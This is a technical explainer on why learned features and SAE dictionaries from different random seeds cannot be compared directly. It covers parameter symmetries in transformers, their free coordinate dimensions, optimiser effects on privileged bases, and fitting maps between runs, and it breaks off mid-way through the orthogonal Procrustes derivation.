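# Comparing learned features across random seeds: arbitrary coordinates and shared computation

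## Why features from two training runs cannot be compared directly

A neural network starts training with random weights. A number called the seed initializes the random number generator that determines these weights and, in most set-ups, the order of the training data. Researchers call one network trained from one seed a run. Two runs with the same architecture, data and training recipe but different seeds can end with very different weights, even when they perform their task equally well.

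Interpretability research studies what trained networks compute, and its results often describe a single training run. Suppose a researcher finds a direction inside a language model that tracks whether the subject of a sentence is plural. She retrains the model with a new random seed, looks along the same direction, and finds only noise. The new model may lack the feature, or it may store it along a different direction. She can't tell which by looking along the old direction, because nothing makes the axes of one run correspond to those of the other.

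### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

At each layer, and for each position in the input, a network computes a list of numbers. This list is the activation, and it is a vector in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries (512 in Pythia-70m, a small open language model). In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, most of the attention goes to the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out normalisation steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as

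h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the vector for the input token and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward (MLP) blocks so far.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a plural subject or a curved edge in an image. Researchers usually model it as a direction φ in activation space. The dot product of φ with the activation vector h measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h should change the network's behaviour correspondingly. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict a concept and to matter causally for it. They consider straight directions a useful approximation, since some features seem to need curved or multi-dimensional shapes.

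Single neurons make poor features, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is that networks pack more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for unpacking them. It is a small model that takes activations from a finished network and rebuilds each one from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns the activation into a longer list, z = σ(W_in h + b_in), where the function σ sets negative values to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = W_out z + b_out. In the standard version, training minimises

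‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries of z, which makes z sparse by driving most of them to zero. Each entry of z is one SAE feature, and the matching column of W_out is its decoder direction, the vector the feature adds to the reconstruction when active.

The feature direction φ, the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns are all lists of coordinates along one run's axes, which form that run's coordinate frame.

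### One function in two coordinate frames

A network with one hidden layer is enough to show how a feature can move. Suppose the input x has two entries, each independently +1 or −1 at random, where x₁ represents whether the subject is plural and x₂ represents whether the verb is in the past tense. The network computes a hidden vector h = Ux and an output y = Vh = VUx, where U and V are matrices. Let U be the identity and V = (2, 3), so that h = (x₁, x₂) and y = 2x₁ + 3x₂.

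Let R be a quarter turn, which sends any vector (a, b) to (−b, a) and so changes the direction of every nonzero vector in the plane. A second network uses RU in place of U and VR⁻¹ in place of V. Its output is VR⁻¹RUx = VUx, which matches the first network's output for every input. Its hidden vector is h′ = Rh = (−x₂, x₁) and its output weights are (−3, 2). For the input (1, −1), the first network has the hidden vector (1, −1) and the second has (1, 1), and both output −1.

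Suppose we next train a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict plurality from the first network's hidden vector. It learns the weights w = (1, 0), and the sign of w·h gives the right answer every time. On the second network, the same probe returns w·h′ = −x₂, which is the tense with its sign flipped, so it is right about plurality half the time, no better than guessing. A new probe trained on the second network would learn (0, 1), which is Rw, and be right every time. The second network still represents plurality, but along a different direction, so the first probe's failure is not evidence that the feature is missing.

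The training objective favours neither of these networks, because the loss depends only on the output. If the initial weights are independent Gaussian draws of equal variance and the optimiser is plain gradient descent, then rotating the hidden layer at the start rotates the whole path of training in the same way. Every rotated version of the finished network is therefore exactly as likely as the original, and the seed determines which one training produces.

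Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, calls this gauge freedom, a term from physics. The coordinate frame can change, with matching changes to the weights, without changing the function the network computes. Where the next layer applies a linear map to h, R can be any invertible matrix, so the hidden space can stretch and shear as well as rotate. A real transformer's nonlinearities and normalisation layers determine how much of this freedom remains.

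Cain tested how the freedom to choose coordinates affects common measurements by inserting an invertible matrix after the hidden layer of a trained digit classifier and its inverse into the next layer. The predictions agreed on every test image, and the raw output scores moved by at most about 0.000015. But the cosine similarity between pairs of activations (the cosine of the angle between them) changed by 0.13 on average. Each activation's ten nearest neighbours also changed. The mean overlap between the old and new lists (shared members divided by all members of the two lists) was 0.72, or roughly eight shared neighbours in ten. A small image network trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset had a smaller cosine change, 0.05, and almost the same neighbour overlap. The experiment shows that the freedom exists and that popular similarity measures are sensitive to it, but because Cain put the transformations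 in by hand, it doesn't show how two seeds actually differ.

A natural response is to look for invariants, which are quantities that stay the same under every change of coordinates in a stated class. Which quantities are invariant depends on the class. Rotations preserve the cosine between two activations from the same run because they preserve lengths and angles, but stretching can change it. If a linear probe can read plurality from the hidden layer, some linear probe can still do so after any invertible linear map. But even rotations can change the cosine between a direction from run A and a direction from run B, because each run's coordinates can rotate independently. The researcher relies on this last comparison when she looks along the old direction in the new run.

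There is recent evidence that real seeds behave like the toy example. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) applied SAEs trained on one seed's residual stream to another seed's, in a tiny transformer and in Pythia-70m. Reconstruction was worse than predicting the average activation. After one fitted rotation, reconstruction quality was nearly as good as on the SAE's own run. The work is a preprint by an independent researcher and covers only small models, but the results match what we would expect from the two-layer network.

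### Four levels at which runs can agree

"The second run has the same feature" can mean at least four things.

The weakest claim is that the runs behave alike. This is fairly well established for language models. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family of open models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, and reported that language modelling stays "largely stable" across them, with some exceptions. Similar behaviour is only weak evidence of similar internals, as the two-layer networks show.

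Two runs can also be compared by the information they contain. Both contain plurality, for example, if a new probe trained on each run can decode it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a network can encode a property that its later layers never use. Successful probes therefore show that the information is available in both runs, but not whether either run uses it.

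The subspace that carries the information can also differ between runs. Hidden layers usually have far more dimensions than any one property needs. If the toy network were widened to 64 hidden dimensions, with plurality and tense confined to one plane, a rotation within that plane would move both feature directions but leave the plane in place, while a rotation of the whole space could move the plane itself.

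The strictest level of comparison is whether each individual direction φ in one run has a counterpart in the other. The answer means very little in the raw coordinates, but it may mean a lot after we fit a map between the two runs' coordinate systems.

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) describes a small experiment in which networks held matching information in different raw subspaces. Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers from different seeds to predict a four-state Markov chain, a process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. All three reached close to the best possible accuracy, but their weights had almost no similarity. In each run, a three-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional hidden state was enough to do the task, and removing it cut accuracy to chance. These subspaces were nearly orthogonal in raw coordinates,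 with overlaps of 0.02 to 0.04. Yet canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of two sets of measurements that correlate best, gave correlations near 0.99.

The near-orthogonality is not very informative, because unrelated coordinate frames would produce low overlap anyway. On the usual scale, where identical subspaces score 1, two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space overlap by 3/64 on average, or about 0.05. Schiffman's better evidence for a shared computation comes from eigenvalues, which do not depend on the choice of basis. A linear map fitted to the step-by-step dynamics in each subspace had eigenvalues that closely matched those of the true Markov chain.

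### Model seeds and SAE seeds

People often confuse the model seed, which is used to train the network, with the SAE seed, which is used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on an existing network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only the SAE seed. They trained each SAE on the same language model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the SAE's initial weights. A large share of the resulting features had no close counterpart in the other SAE.

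Both SAEs take the same activations as input, in the same coordinate frame, so a rotation of the model cannot explain their disagreement. It must come from the training of the SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose attribute it to a loss function with many local optima. The order of features in an SAE's dictionary is arbitrary, so they matched each feature to its best available partner before comparing.

With different model seeds, more can go wrong at once:

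| What the researcher trains | Where a mismatch can come from |
|---|---|
| One model, two SAEs on it | SAE training |
| Two models, one SAE carried from the first to the second | The coordinate frame, or the models' features |
| Two models, a new SAE on each | The coordinate frame, the models' features, or SAE training |

When a study of the last kind reports that only some features recur, its result combines differences between the models with differences between the SAEs. The study has to measure how much two SAEs trained on the same model disagree before it can attribute any of the mismatch to the model seed.

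### Earlier work on convergent learning

The question predates both SAEs and transformers. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random initial weights. The networks' accuracies on ImageNet were between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each unit in one network, the researchers found the unit in another whose activity correlated most strongly with its own. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of units had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers and was 75% in the fifth.

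A unit with no match in another network may still represent something that the other network has learned. Li and colleagues suggested that one network might use six units to span a subspace of face detectors while another uses five, leaving one unit unmatched. When they matched each first-layer unit to a weighted sum of units instead of a single unit, an average of 4.7 units was enough to predict it reasonably well. They concluded that some features recur and others do not, and that networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the particular units that span them. In the third to fifth layers, even weighted sums predicted poorly, which they could not explain, so the evidence for shared subspaces comes mainly from early layers.

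Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave the best-known statement of the hope that features recur. It was one of three deliberately speculative claims in *Zoom In*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." (A circuit is a group of features together with the weights connecting them.) They had found curve detectors in four image architectures, but called this evidence "anecdotal". They also noted a weakness in correlation studies, which is that different features can fire on many of the same pictures, as detectors for fur texture and dog bodies do.

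The universality claim now has two versions. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which runs converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the representations themselves converge. They find decent support for the weak version, but support for the strong version relies on similarity scores that recent studies have found fragile.

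### What a single run can support

Much research planning depends on whether features recur across models. Olah and colleagues wrote that if features recur widely, researchers could build something like a periodic table of visual features and use it across models. If most features do not recur, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year. A probe built on one run will probably need refitting after retraining, even if the new run represents everything the old one did.

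A careful description of one network may also partly describe accidents of its training. Schiffman gives this as the reason to study what independent runs have in common. Hu and colleagues make the search for invariants the last of their five principles for inferring mechanisms, and note that an explanation can be stable at one level and unstable below it. In their examples, the algorithm a circuit carries out stays fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carry it out change, and SAE features differ between seeds while the subspaces they occupy reappear. A finding such as "this model has a plurality direction" may be true of the run it came from, but it may not hold for the next run if the claim depends on the direction itself and not just on the model representing plurality.

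## Which coordinates a transformer leaves free

The toy network in the previous section had no nonlinearity, so any invertible matrix could change the coordinates of its hidden layer. A transformer has nonlinear functions and normalisation steps between its weight matrices, and these rule out nearly all such changes in some parts of the network and hardly any in others. A researcher therefore has to know which part her activations came from before she can dismiss a difference between two runs as a change of coordinates.

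As in the toy network, the test for a free change of coordinates is whether an invertible matrix in one layer and its inverse in the next cancel for every input, across whatever lies between them. Zhao, Walters and Yu call a change that passes this test a parameter space symmetry in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025).

### Neurons in the feed-forward blocks

A feed-forward (MLP) block computes

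y = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where the activation function σ acts on each neuron separately. A rotation does not pass through σ. Take ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and the quarter turn that sends (a, b) to (−b, a). ReLU changes (1, −1) to (1, 0), and the turn then gives (0, 1). In the opposite order, the turn gives (1, 1) and ReLU leaves that alone.

We can reorder the neurons in a transformer's MLP block without changing its output, provided we reorder the weights to match, because the same activation function applies to every neuron. If P is the reordering, then PW₁, Pb₁ and W₂P⁻¹ produce the same output as the original weights. Each block of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI, has 3,072 neurons and therefore more than 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ equivalent orderings. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* that each block can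 have its own ordering.

ReLU also allows positive scaling. For any c > 0, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the output. GELU, the smoother function in GPT-2, does not have this property, since GELU(1) is about 0.84 but GELU(2) is about 1.95, more than twice as much. In the SwiGLU blocks of Llama-style models, a neuron's activation is the product of a nonlinear gate and a linear term. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, notes that we can scale the linear term and undo this in the outgoing weights. The factor can be negative, so the same neuron may appear with opposite signs in two runs, and anyone matching SwiGLU neurons by correlation should also accept strong negative correlations.

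No free transformation mixes neurons, so their axes form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture singles them out. A single coordinate can therefore carry meaning, which is why it made sense for Li and colleagues to match image-classifier units one by one. A free change of coordinates could not have produced their unmatched units, so those runs distributed computation differently among neurons.

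This section covers the known symmetries, but some architectures have more. Zhao and colleagues report proofs that, under certain conditions, permutations and sign flips account for all the redundancy in tanh networks. ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries. For example, neurons that compute ReLU(0·x + 0) and ReLU(0·x − 1) both output zero for every x, but no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other.

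### Attention heads

An attention head decides how much one token should draw on another by comparing a query q = W_Q x with a key k = W_K y, where x and y are the normalised residual vectors at the two positions. Up to a constant, the score is

qᵀk = xᵀW_QᵀW_K y.

An attention score depends on the query and key matrices only through their product, W_QᵀW_K. For any invertible matrix Λ, we can replace W_Q with ΛW_Q and W_K with Λ⁻ᵀW_K (the inverse transpose), and every score stays the same because (Λq)ᵀ(Λ⁻ᵀk) = qᵀk. In a head with 64 dimensions, Λ has 64² = 4,096 free entries.

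A softmax turns the scores into weights aⱼ, and the head uses them to average the value vectors vⱼ = W_V xⱼ before W_O maps the result into the residual stream. Multiplying every value vector by an invertible matrix G multiplies the average by G, since Σ aⱼGvⱼ = G Σ aⱼvⱼ. Replacing W_V with GW_V and W_O with W_O G⁻¹ therefore leaves the head's output unchanged, which gives each head another 4,096 free dimensions. Reordering the heads in a layer also leaves the layer's output unchanged.

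These stretches make lengths and angles inside a head unreliable. For example, the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. If we divide the second key coordinate by ten and multiply the second query coordinate by ten, the keys become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.98, but every token attends exactly as before.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove that no fixed inner product stays the same under every coordinate change allowed at a query or key. They apply this to KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity, so two networks that compute the same function could discard different tokens. They propose instead to measure the distance between two keys by the mean squared change in attention score when one replaces the other, averaged over the queries that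 occur. This distance is the same in every equivalent network.

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) removes most of the query-key freedom. It splits a head's coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. For two tokens a distance τ apart, the score becomes qᵀR(τ)k, where R(τ) contains all these small rotations. If Λ changes the queries and Λ′ the keys, then leaving the scores alone requires

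ΛᵀR(τ)Λ′ = R(τ) for every τ.

Setting τ = 0 gives Λ′ = Λ⁻ᵀ, as before. The other values of τ require Λ′ to commute with every R(τ). When each pair rotates at its own speed, Λ′ can only rotate and scale each pair separately. A 64-dimensional head has 32 pairs with two free numbers each, so 64 of the 4,096 dimensions remain free. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) and *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reach the same result, and the latter confirms that values and outputs keep their full freedom. The cosine between two keys can still change, because each pair can have a different scale.

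Many models also make several query heads share one key and value head, which saves memory. The coordinates can then be chosen freely for each group of heads, but not separately for each head within it. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* shows this for queries and keys, and *Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) shows it for rotations of the values.

### The residual stream

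Every block reads the residual stream through a normalisation step. In the simplest version, RMSNorm, that step divides the vector by its root-mean-square size:

RMSNorm(x) = √d · x / ‖x‖.

A rotation R preserves length, so RMSNorm(Rx) = R·RMSNorm(x). A stretch generally changes different vectors' lengths by different factors, so it doesn't pass through.

*ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work on compressing models and lists how each matrix must change when the residual stream is rotated. We rotate every token and position embedding by R, then replace each matrix W that reads from the stream (query, key, value, the first feed-forward matrix and the final output matrix) with WR⁻¹ and each matrix W that writes to it with RW. In every block, R⁻¹ undoes the rotation of the input and R rotates the output before it returns to the stream, so the model's predictions do not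 change.

All layers must share the same rotation R because the residual stream adds their outputs, and Rx + Ry = R(x + y) requires the same rotation on both terms. If two runs differ only by this symmetry, a single rotation must therefore map one run onto the other at every layer. A separate rotation for each layer could fit the data better, but nothing in the architecture justifies treating the differences between those rotations as just changes of coordinates.

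Real models have two complications. The first is that normalisation layers usually multiply each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain, and unequal gains do not commute with a rotation. However, the next operation is always a matrix multiplication, so we can multiply each column of that matrix by the corresponding gain and remove the gains from the normalisation step. The network still computes the same function.

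GPT-2 uses LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates before rescaling, which removes the part of the vector that points along (1, 1, …, 1). In three dimensions, subtracting the mean turns (1, 1, 1) into zero. But if we first rotate the vector onto the first axis, where it is (1.73, 0, 0), subtracting the mean leaves (1.15, −0.58, −0.58). *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) explains that the rotations that give the same result before or after LayerNorm are the ones that keep the (1, 1, …, 1) direction fixed.

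We can recover the other rotations by replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm. Whatever a block writes along the all-ones direction has no effect, because every later LayerNorm removes it. We can therefore subtract the mean from each embedding, each column of each writing matrix and each output bias without changing the model's output. The stream then always has mean zero, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same result. Once we make the replacement, any rotation of the stream is an exact symmetry of the model.

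Gong and colleagues list LayerNorm with folded gains among the exact cases, but folding the gains does not remove the mean subtraction. Their test is consistent with this. They rotated a randomly initialised transformer of about a million parameters and measured the largest change in its next-token predictions. The change was essentially zero with RMSNorm and very small but visible with LayerNorm. Giving each matrix its own random rotation caused a much larger change. Because the network was untrained, the test doesn't show how large the LayerNorm error is in a trained model.

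### Counting the free dimensions in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and every head has 64 dimensions. Its residual stream has 768. The attention heads therefore contribute

144 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648

free dimensions, with the factor of 2 covering the query-key and value-output changes. This count needs heads that do not share keys and values and a model without RoPE. GPT-2 meets both conditions, since it adds learned position vectors at the input instead.

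The rotations of a d-dimensional space form a family with d(d − 1)/2 dimensions, which is 294,528 for d = 768. This count applies to the converted model with RMSNorm, which allows every rotation. With LayerNorm left in place, the rotations must fix one direction, so the count falls to 767 × 766/2 = 293,761. Van Nierop uses this smaller number and arrives at 1,473,409 in total, or 1.3% of the model's parameters.

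Even the smaller count holds only under a condition. GPT-2 uses one matrix both to embed its input tokens and to score its output tokens. Folding in the gains of the last LayerNorm changes only the output copy, so we then have to store two different matrices. If we keep one shared matrix and the gains are unequal, a general rotation changes the predictions. Van Nierop's count avoids this problem because he applies the rotation directly to the vectors at both ends of the network.

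The total is also a lower bound. Van Nierop says that he may not have found the full symmetry group, and there are more free directions. Those along the all-ones vector add 46,104 dimensions in the output matrices and biases of the 12 layers. The key biases add another 9,216, since a key bias shifts all of a query's scores equally and the softmax cancels the shift. Neuron and head permutations add no dimensions because they are discrete.

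The same formula can overstate the freedom in newer architectures. Van Nierop gives 201 million dimensions for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which has 80 layers of 64 heads with 128 dimensions each. But LLaMA uses RoPE, which reduces the query-key part from 84 million to about 0.66 million, so the total is closer to 118 million.

### A symmetry of the function may not be a symmetry of training

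A rotated network performs exactly as well as the original, but training may not be equally likely to produce both. That depends on the initial weights and the optimiser. We asserted in the previous section that Gaussian initial weights and plain gradient descent make all rotations of the toy network equally likely. A short argument shows the same for a transformer.

Let θ be the list of all the weights, and write Rθ for the weights after the shared rotation. Because R only rotates the rows or columns of each matrix, it acts on the whole list as an orthogonal map, one that preserves lengths. The loss L satisfies L(Rθ) = L(θ) for every θ, and the chain rule then gives

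∇L(Rθ) = R∇L(θ).

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η from the rotated weights leads to

Rθ − η∇L(Rθ) = R(θ − η∇L(θ)),

which is the rotated version of the step from the original weights. The same holds for every later step if the data arrive in the same order. A run that starts at Rθ₀ therefore ends at exactly R times the endpoint of the run that starts at θ₀.

If the initial entries of each matrix are independent Gaussian draws with equal variance, rotating the matrix does not change its distribution. Rθ₀ is then as likely a starting point as θ₀, and the two endpoints are equally likely too. Since this is true for every R, the run's final coordinate frame is a uniformly random (Haar-random) rotation, and the frames of two seeds have no relation to each other.

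The argument still holds with momentum and ordinary weight decay, because both commute with rotations, but it fails when each coordinate has its own learned gain. We can fold the gains into the neighbouring weights after training, but the optimiser updates the unfolded weights, where the coordinates are already distinct.

The argument also fails for stretches, even with plain gradient descent. If we multiply a head's query weights by c and divide its key weights by c, the function stays the same, but Kim shows that the query gradient shrinks by a factor of c and the key gradient grows by c. The next training step is therefore no longer the stretched version of the old one. Kim also shows that stretches can change which attention heads are pruned when gradients are used to judge importance. Two versions of one sentiment classifier made identical predictions, but gradient scores selected different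 heads for removal. After pruning, one was 50.92% accurate and the other 94.84%.

Weight decay is another reason to expect training to use little of the freedom to stretch. It penalises the sum of squared weights, which rotations preserve and stretches generally change, as Bento and Seabra point out. For a query-key pair, the penalty is smallest when the two matrices have similar sizes. Kim found that balancing the pairs in eight public models required scaling factors of only 0.837 to 1.077. If we count only rotations, each head has 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 free dimensions on each side instead of 4,096, and GPT-2's attention total drops from 1,179,648 to 580,608. Of this freedom, gradient descent would randomise only the rotations uniformly.

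Most language models, however, train with Adam or a variant of it. Adam keeps a running estimate of the typical gradient size for each weight and divides that weight's update by it. On the first step, this leaves little more than the sign of each gradient entry. For example, Adam turns a gradient of (3, 1) into a step proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), and the step is again proportional to (1, 1). Rotating that step back gives (1.41, 0). Adam therefore moves the two equivalent networks in different directions, so the proof above no longer applies.

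Permutations and sign flips commute with Adam, so if Adam makes some residual coordinates special, they can be different ones in each run. Coordinate 17 might be unusual in one run and coordinate 402 in the next. MLP neurons also end up in a random order, whether the optimiser is Adam or gradient descent.

Some newer optimisers do commute with rotations. Muon, which Gong and colleagues use as a baseline, replaces a gradient matrix with singular value decomposition USVᵀ by approximately UVᵀ, so rotating the gradient rotates the update in the same way. But Gong and colleagues note that developers commonly use Adam-style updates for the embeddings and the output matrix. The embeddings write to the residual stream and the output matrix reads from it, so a model trained this way could still acquire preferred axes.

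### Evidence for special axes in trained transformers

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that trained transformers have preferred axes. It starts from Tim Dettmers's observation that a few residual coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any others. Such outliers are surprising because, if the axes were randomly oriented, a strong feature should spread over many coordinates.

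Elhage and colleagues studied a 200-million-parameter model with a 1,280-dimensional residual stream. A typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in the test batch. As a more general measure, they computed the kurtosis of each activation's coordinates, a number that grows when a few values are much larger than the rest. If features point in random directions, the coordinates should look like Gaussian draws and the kurtosis should be 3. It was far higher in the trained model, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations.

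LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the outliers, so they then trained a model with no mean subtraction and a single gain for all coordinates, which makes the network fully rotation-invariant. It performed as well as the original, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme. Rotating the trained model's weights barely affected its test loss, which confirms the residual-stream symmetry in practice. This result also counts against the idea that the model needs particular axes because of limited numerical precision.

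The most informative experiment separated the axes of the residual stream from the axes in which the layers compute. One model applied the same fixed random rotation between the stream and every layer. Another used a different rotation for each read and each write. Both models performed like the original, and in both the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. In the coordinates where the layers compute, the heavy tails reappeared with the shared rotation but nearly vanished with independent rotations. The special axes therefore seem to arise because many layers train in the same coordinates, and the model does not need these axes to perform well.

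Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam because it was the strongest remaining operation that depends on the choice of axes, but they did not test a different optimiser. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) later introduced OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before computing Adam's running averages, and reported that it largely eliminated the outliers. *S2D* (2026) summarises several further results that also implicate Adam. In one, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 in models trained with Adam but stayed much lower in models trained with stochastic gradient descent. Together, these results make a good case that Adam is the main cause of the outliers.

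Outliers are limited evidence about features, though. In the 2023 model, they affected roughly 2% to 5% of the coordinates in a layer. Those coordinates are clearly special, but high kurtosis doesn't show that a feature such as plurality also lies along an axis. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that no axis is special, because features lying along the axes would give the same value if their strengths followed a Gaussian distribution.

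McCann found that SAEs for Pythia-70m failed on another seed until he fitted a rotation. A fitted rotation would succeed whether the runs had merely shuffled a shared set of axes or had unrelated frames, because a permutation with sign flips is itself a rotation or reflection. To distinguish the two cases, one would have to check whether the best permutation with sign flips works as well as the best rotation.

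### What two runs have in common before any alignment

Researchers can compare runs without fitting a map between them by using invariants, quantities that stay the same when the coordinates change. Yao and colleagues group common measurements by the largest class of transformations that leaves them unchanged. Subspace dimensions and canonical correlations stay the same under any invertible linear map. Cosines, nearest neighbours and linear CKA (a score that compares two runs' tables of inner products between activations) stay the same under rotation and uniform scaling, but not under uneven stretching. Distances and norms stay the same only under rotations, reflections and shifts.

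The class of allowed maps also determines how a feature direction changes between runs. Under an invertible map A, a vector v that we add to activations becomes Av, while the weights w of a linear probe become A⁻ᵀw. These rules agree when A is a rotation, so in the residual stream one rotation can map both kinds of direction to another run. The rules can differ inside an attention head, where A need not be a rotation.

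Rotating and stretching activations also affect SAEs differently. If we rotate the activations and an SAE's dictionary together, its reconstruction error and sparsity don't change. Yao and colleagues show that a stretch changes the reconstruction error, because it changes how much each kind of error counts toward the total. SAEs trained on the keys of two equivalent networks could therefore learn different features even if SAE training were perfectly reliable.

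The table lists the transformations that are free once all normalisation gains are folded into the weights, and the quantities they preserve. The overall scale of the residual stream is also free, because each normalisation step divides it out.

| Component | Free transformations | What we can compare without alignment |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons, GELU | Reordering | Single-neuron activations, after pairing up the neurons |
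| MLP neurons, ReLU | Reordering; positive scaling of each neuron | The same, ignoring scale |
| MLP neurons, SwiGLU | Reordering; nonzero scaling of each neuron | The same, ignoring scale and sign |
| Queries and keys, no RoPE | Any invertible matrix per head, with its inverse transpose on the other side; reordering of heads | Attention scores on the same inputs, after pairing up the heads |
| Queries and keys, RoPE | A rotation and a scale for each coordinate pair | Attention scores; angles between two keys within one coordinate pair |
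| Values and outputs | Any invertible matrix per head, or per group if heads share values | Subspace dimensions; canonical correlations; whether a linear probe can decode a property |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm | One rotation or reflection for all layers; overall scale | Cosines and relative distances among one run's activations; linear CKA |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm | The same, but only rotations and reflections that fix the all-ones direction; any change along that direction | The same, after subtracting each activation's mean |

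## Fitting a map between two runs

An alignment is a map that carries one run's activations onto another's for the same inputs. To fit one, we pass n inputs through both networks, record the activations at the same layer, and stack them as the rows of two matrices, X for the first run and Y for the second. Row i of each matrix comes from the same input. We subtract each column's mean, so that a constant offset between the runs doesn't count as a difference, and then look for the matrix M that minimises

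‖XM − Y‖²,

the sum of all squared errors. M multiplies from the right because the activations are now rows. We can report the result as explained variance (EV), which is 1 − ‖XM − Y‖²/‖Y‖². It is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 for a map that does no better than predicting the average activation, and negative for a map that does worse.

The important decision is which matrices to allow. Every permutation is an orthogonal map (a rotation or reflection), and every orthogonal map is an invertible matrix. Allowing a larger class therefore never worsens the best fit to the same data, but a good fit then shows less about the two runs.

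### Raw coordinates and permutations

The strictest choice is to set M to the identity, which ignores only a difference in offset. A good fit would then show that the two runs share a coordinate frame, which is reasonable to expect of two copies of one model but not of two model seeds. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, fed activations from one image classifier directly into the later layers of another that differed only in its initial weights. The combined network's average cross-entropy against the second network's outputs was 6.99 for a small convolutional network and 4.69 for ResNet-20, both trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Giving every class the same probability would have done better, at 2.30.

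The next choice is to let M reorder the units. Reordering doesn't change the size of X, so the error is smallest for the one-to-one pairing of units that maximises the sum of the corresponding entries of XᵀY. The entry in row i and column j is large when unit i of the first run and unit j of the second are strongly active on the same inputs. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) point out in *Git Re-Basin* that this is a linear assignment problem. The Hungarian algorithm, which *Model Merging* (2026) names as one standard solver, finds the best pairing in polynomial time.

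Matching units greedily, by taking the most correlated pair first, can give a lower total correlation than the best one-to-one matching. Suppose unit 1 in one run correlates at 0.9 with unit A and 0.8 with unit B in the other run, while unit 2 correlates at 0.8 with A and 0.1 with B. Greedy matching pairs 1 with A, which leaves 2 with B, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm maximizes the total, so it pairs 1 with B and 2 with A, for a total of 1.6.

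Ainsworth and colleagues also match units by their weights, without using any data. This is harder because reordering one layer also reorders the inputs of the next, and they prove matching all the layers at once is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers. They instead match one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeat until nothing changes. In their experiments, this worked about as well as matching activations and was orders of magnitude faster.

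A permutation only reorders units, so a good match is strong evidence that the two runs divide their computation among neurons in the same way. Ainsworth and colleagues tested their matches by averaging weights. They reordered the units of one of two ResNets trained independently on CIFAR-10, and the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights then stayed at or below the average of its two end values. On ImageNet, reordering greatly reduced the rise in loss along the line but did not eliminate it.

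Permutations often aren't enough. Csiszárik and colleagues fitted linear maps between runs with most entries pushed to zero. When 80% to 90% of the entries were zero, a map fitted to the activations lost much of its accuracy. A permutation has even more zeros, over 98% for a layer of just 64 units. In a residual stream, a poor permutation match is not evidence that the features differ, because the architecture allows any rotation of the coordinates.

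### Orthogonal Procrustes

Orthogonal Procrustes finds the best rotation or reflection R. Its solution takes only a few lines. Expanding the error gives

‖XR − Y‖² = ‖XR‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY),

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. R preserves lengths, so ‖XR‖² equals ‖X‖² and only the last term depends on R. We need to make tr(RᵀXᵀY) as large as possible.

We now take the singular value decomposition XᵀY = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with entries s₁, s₂, … that are never negative. A trace doesn't change when we move a factor from one end of a product to the other, so

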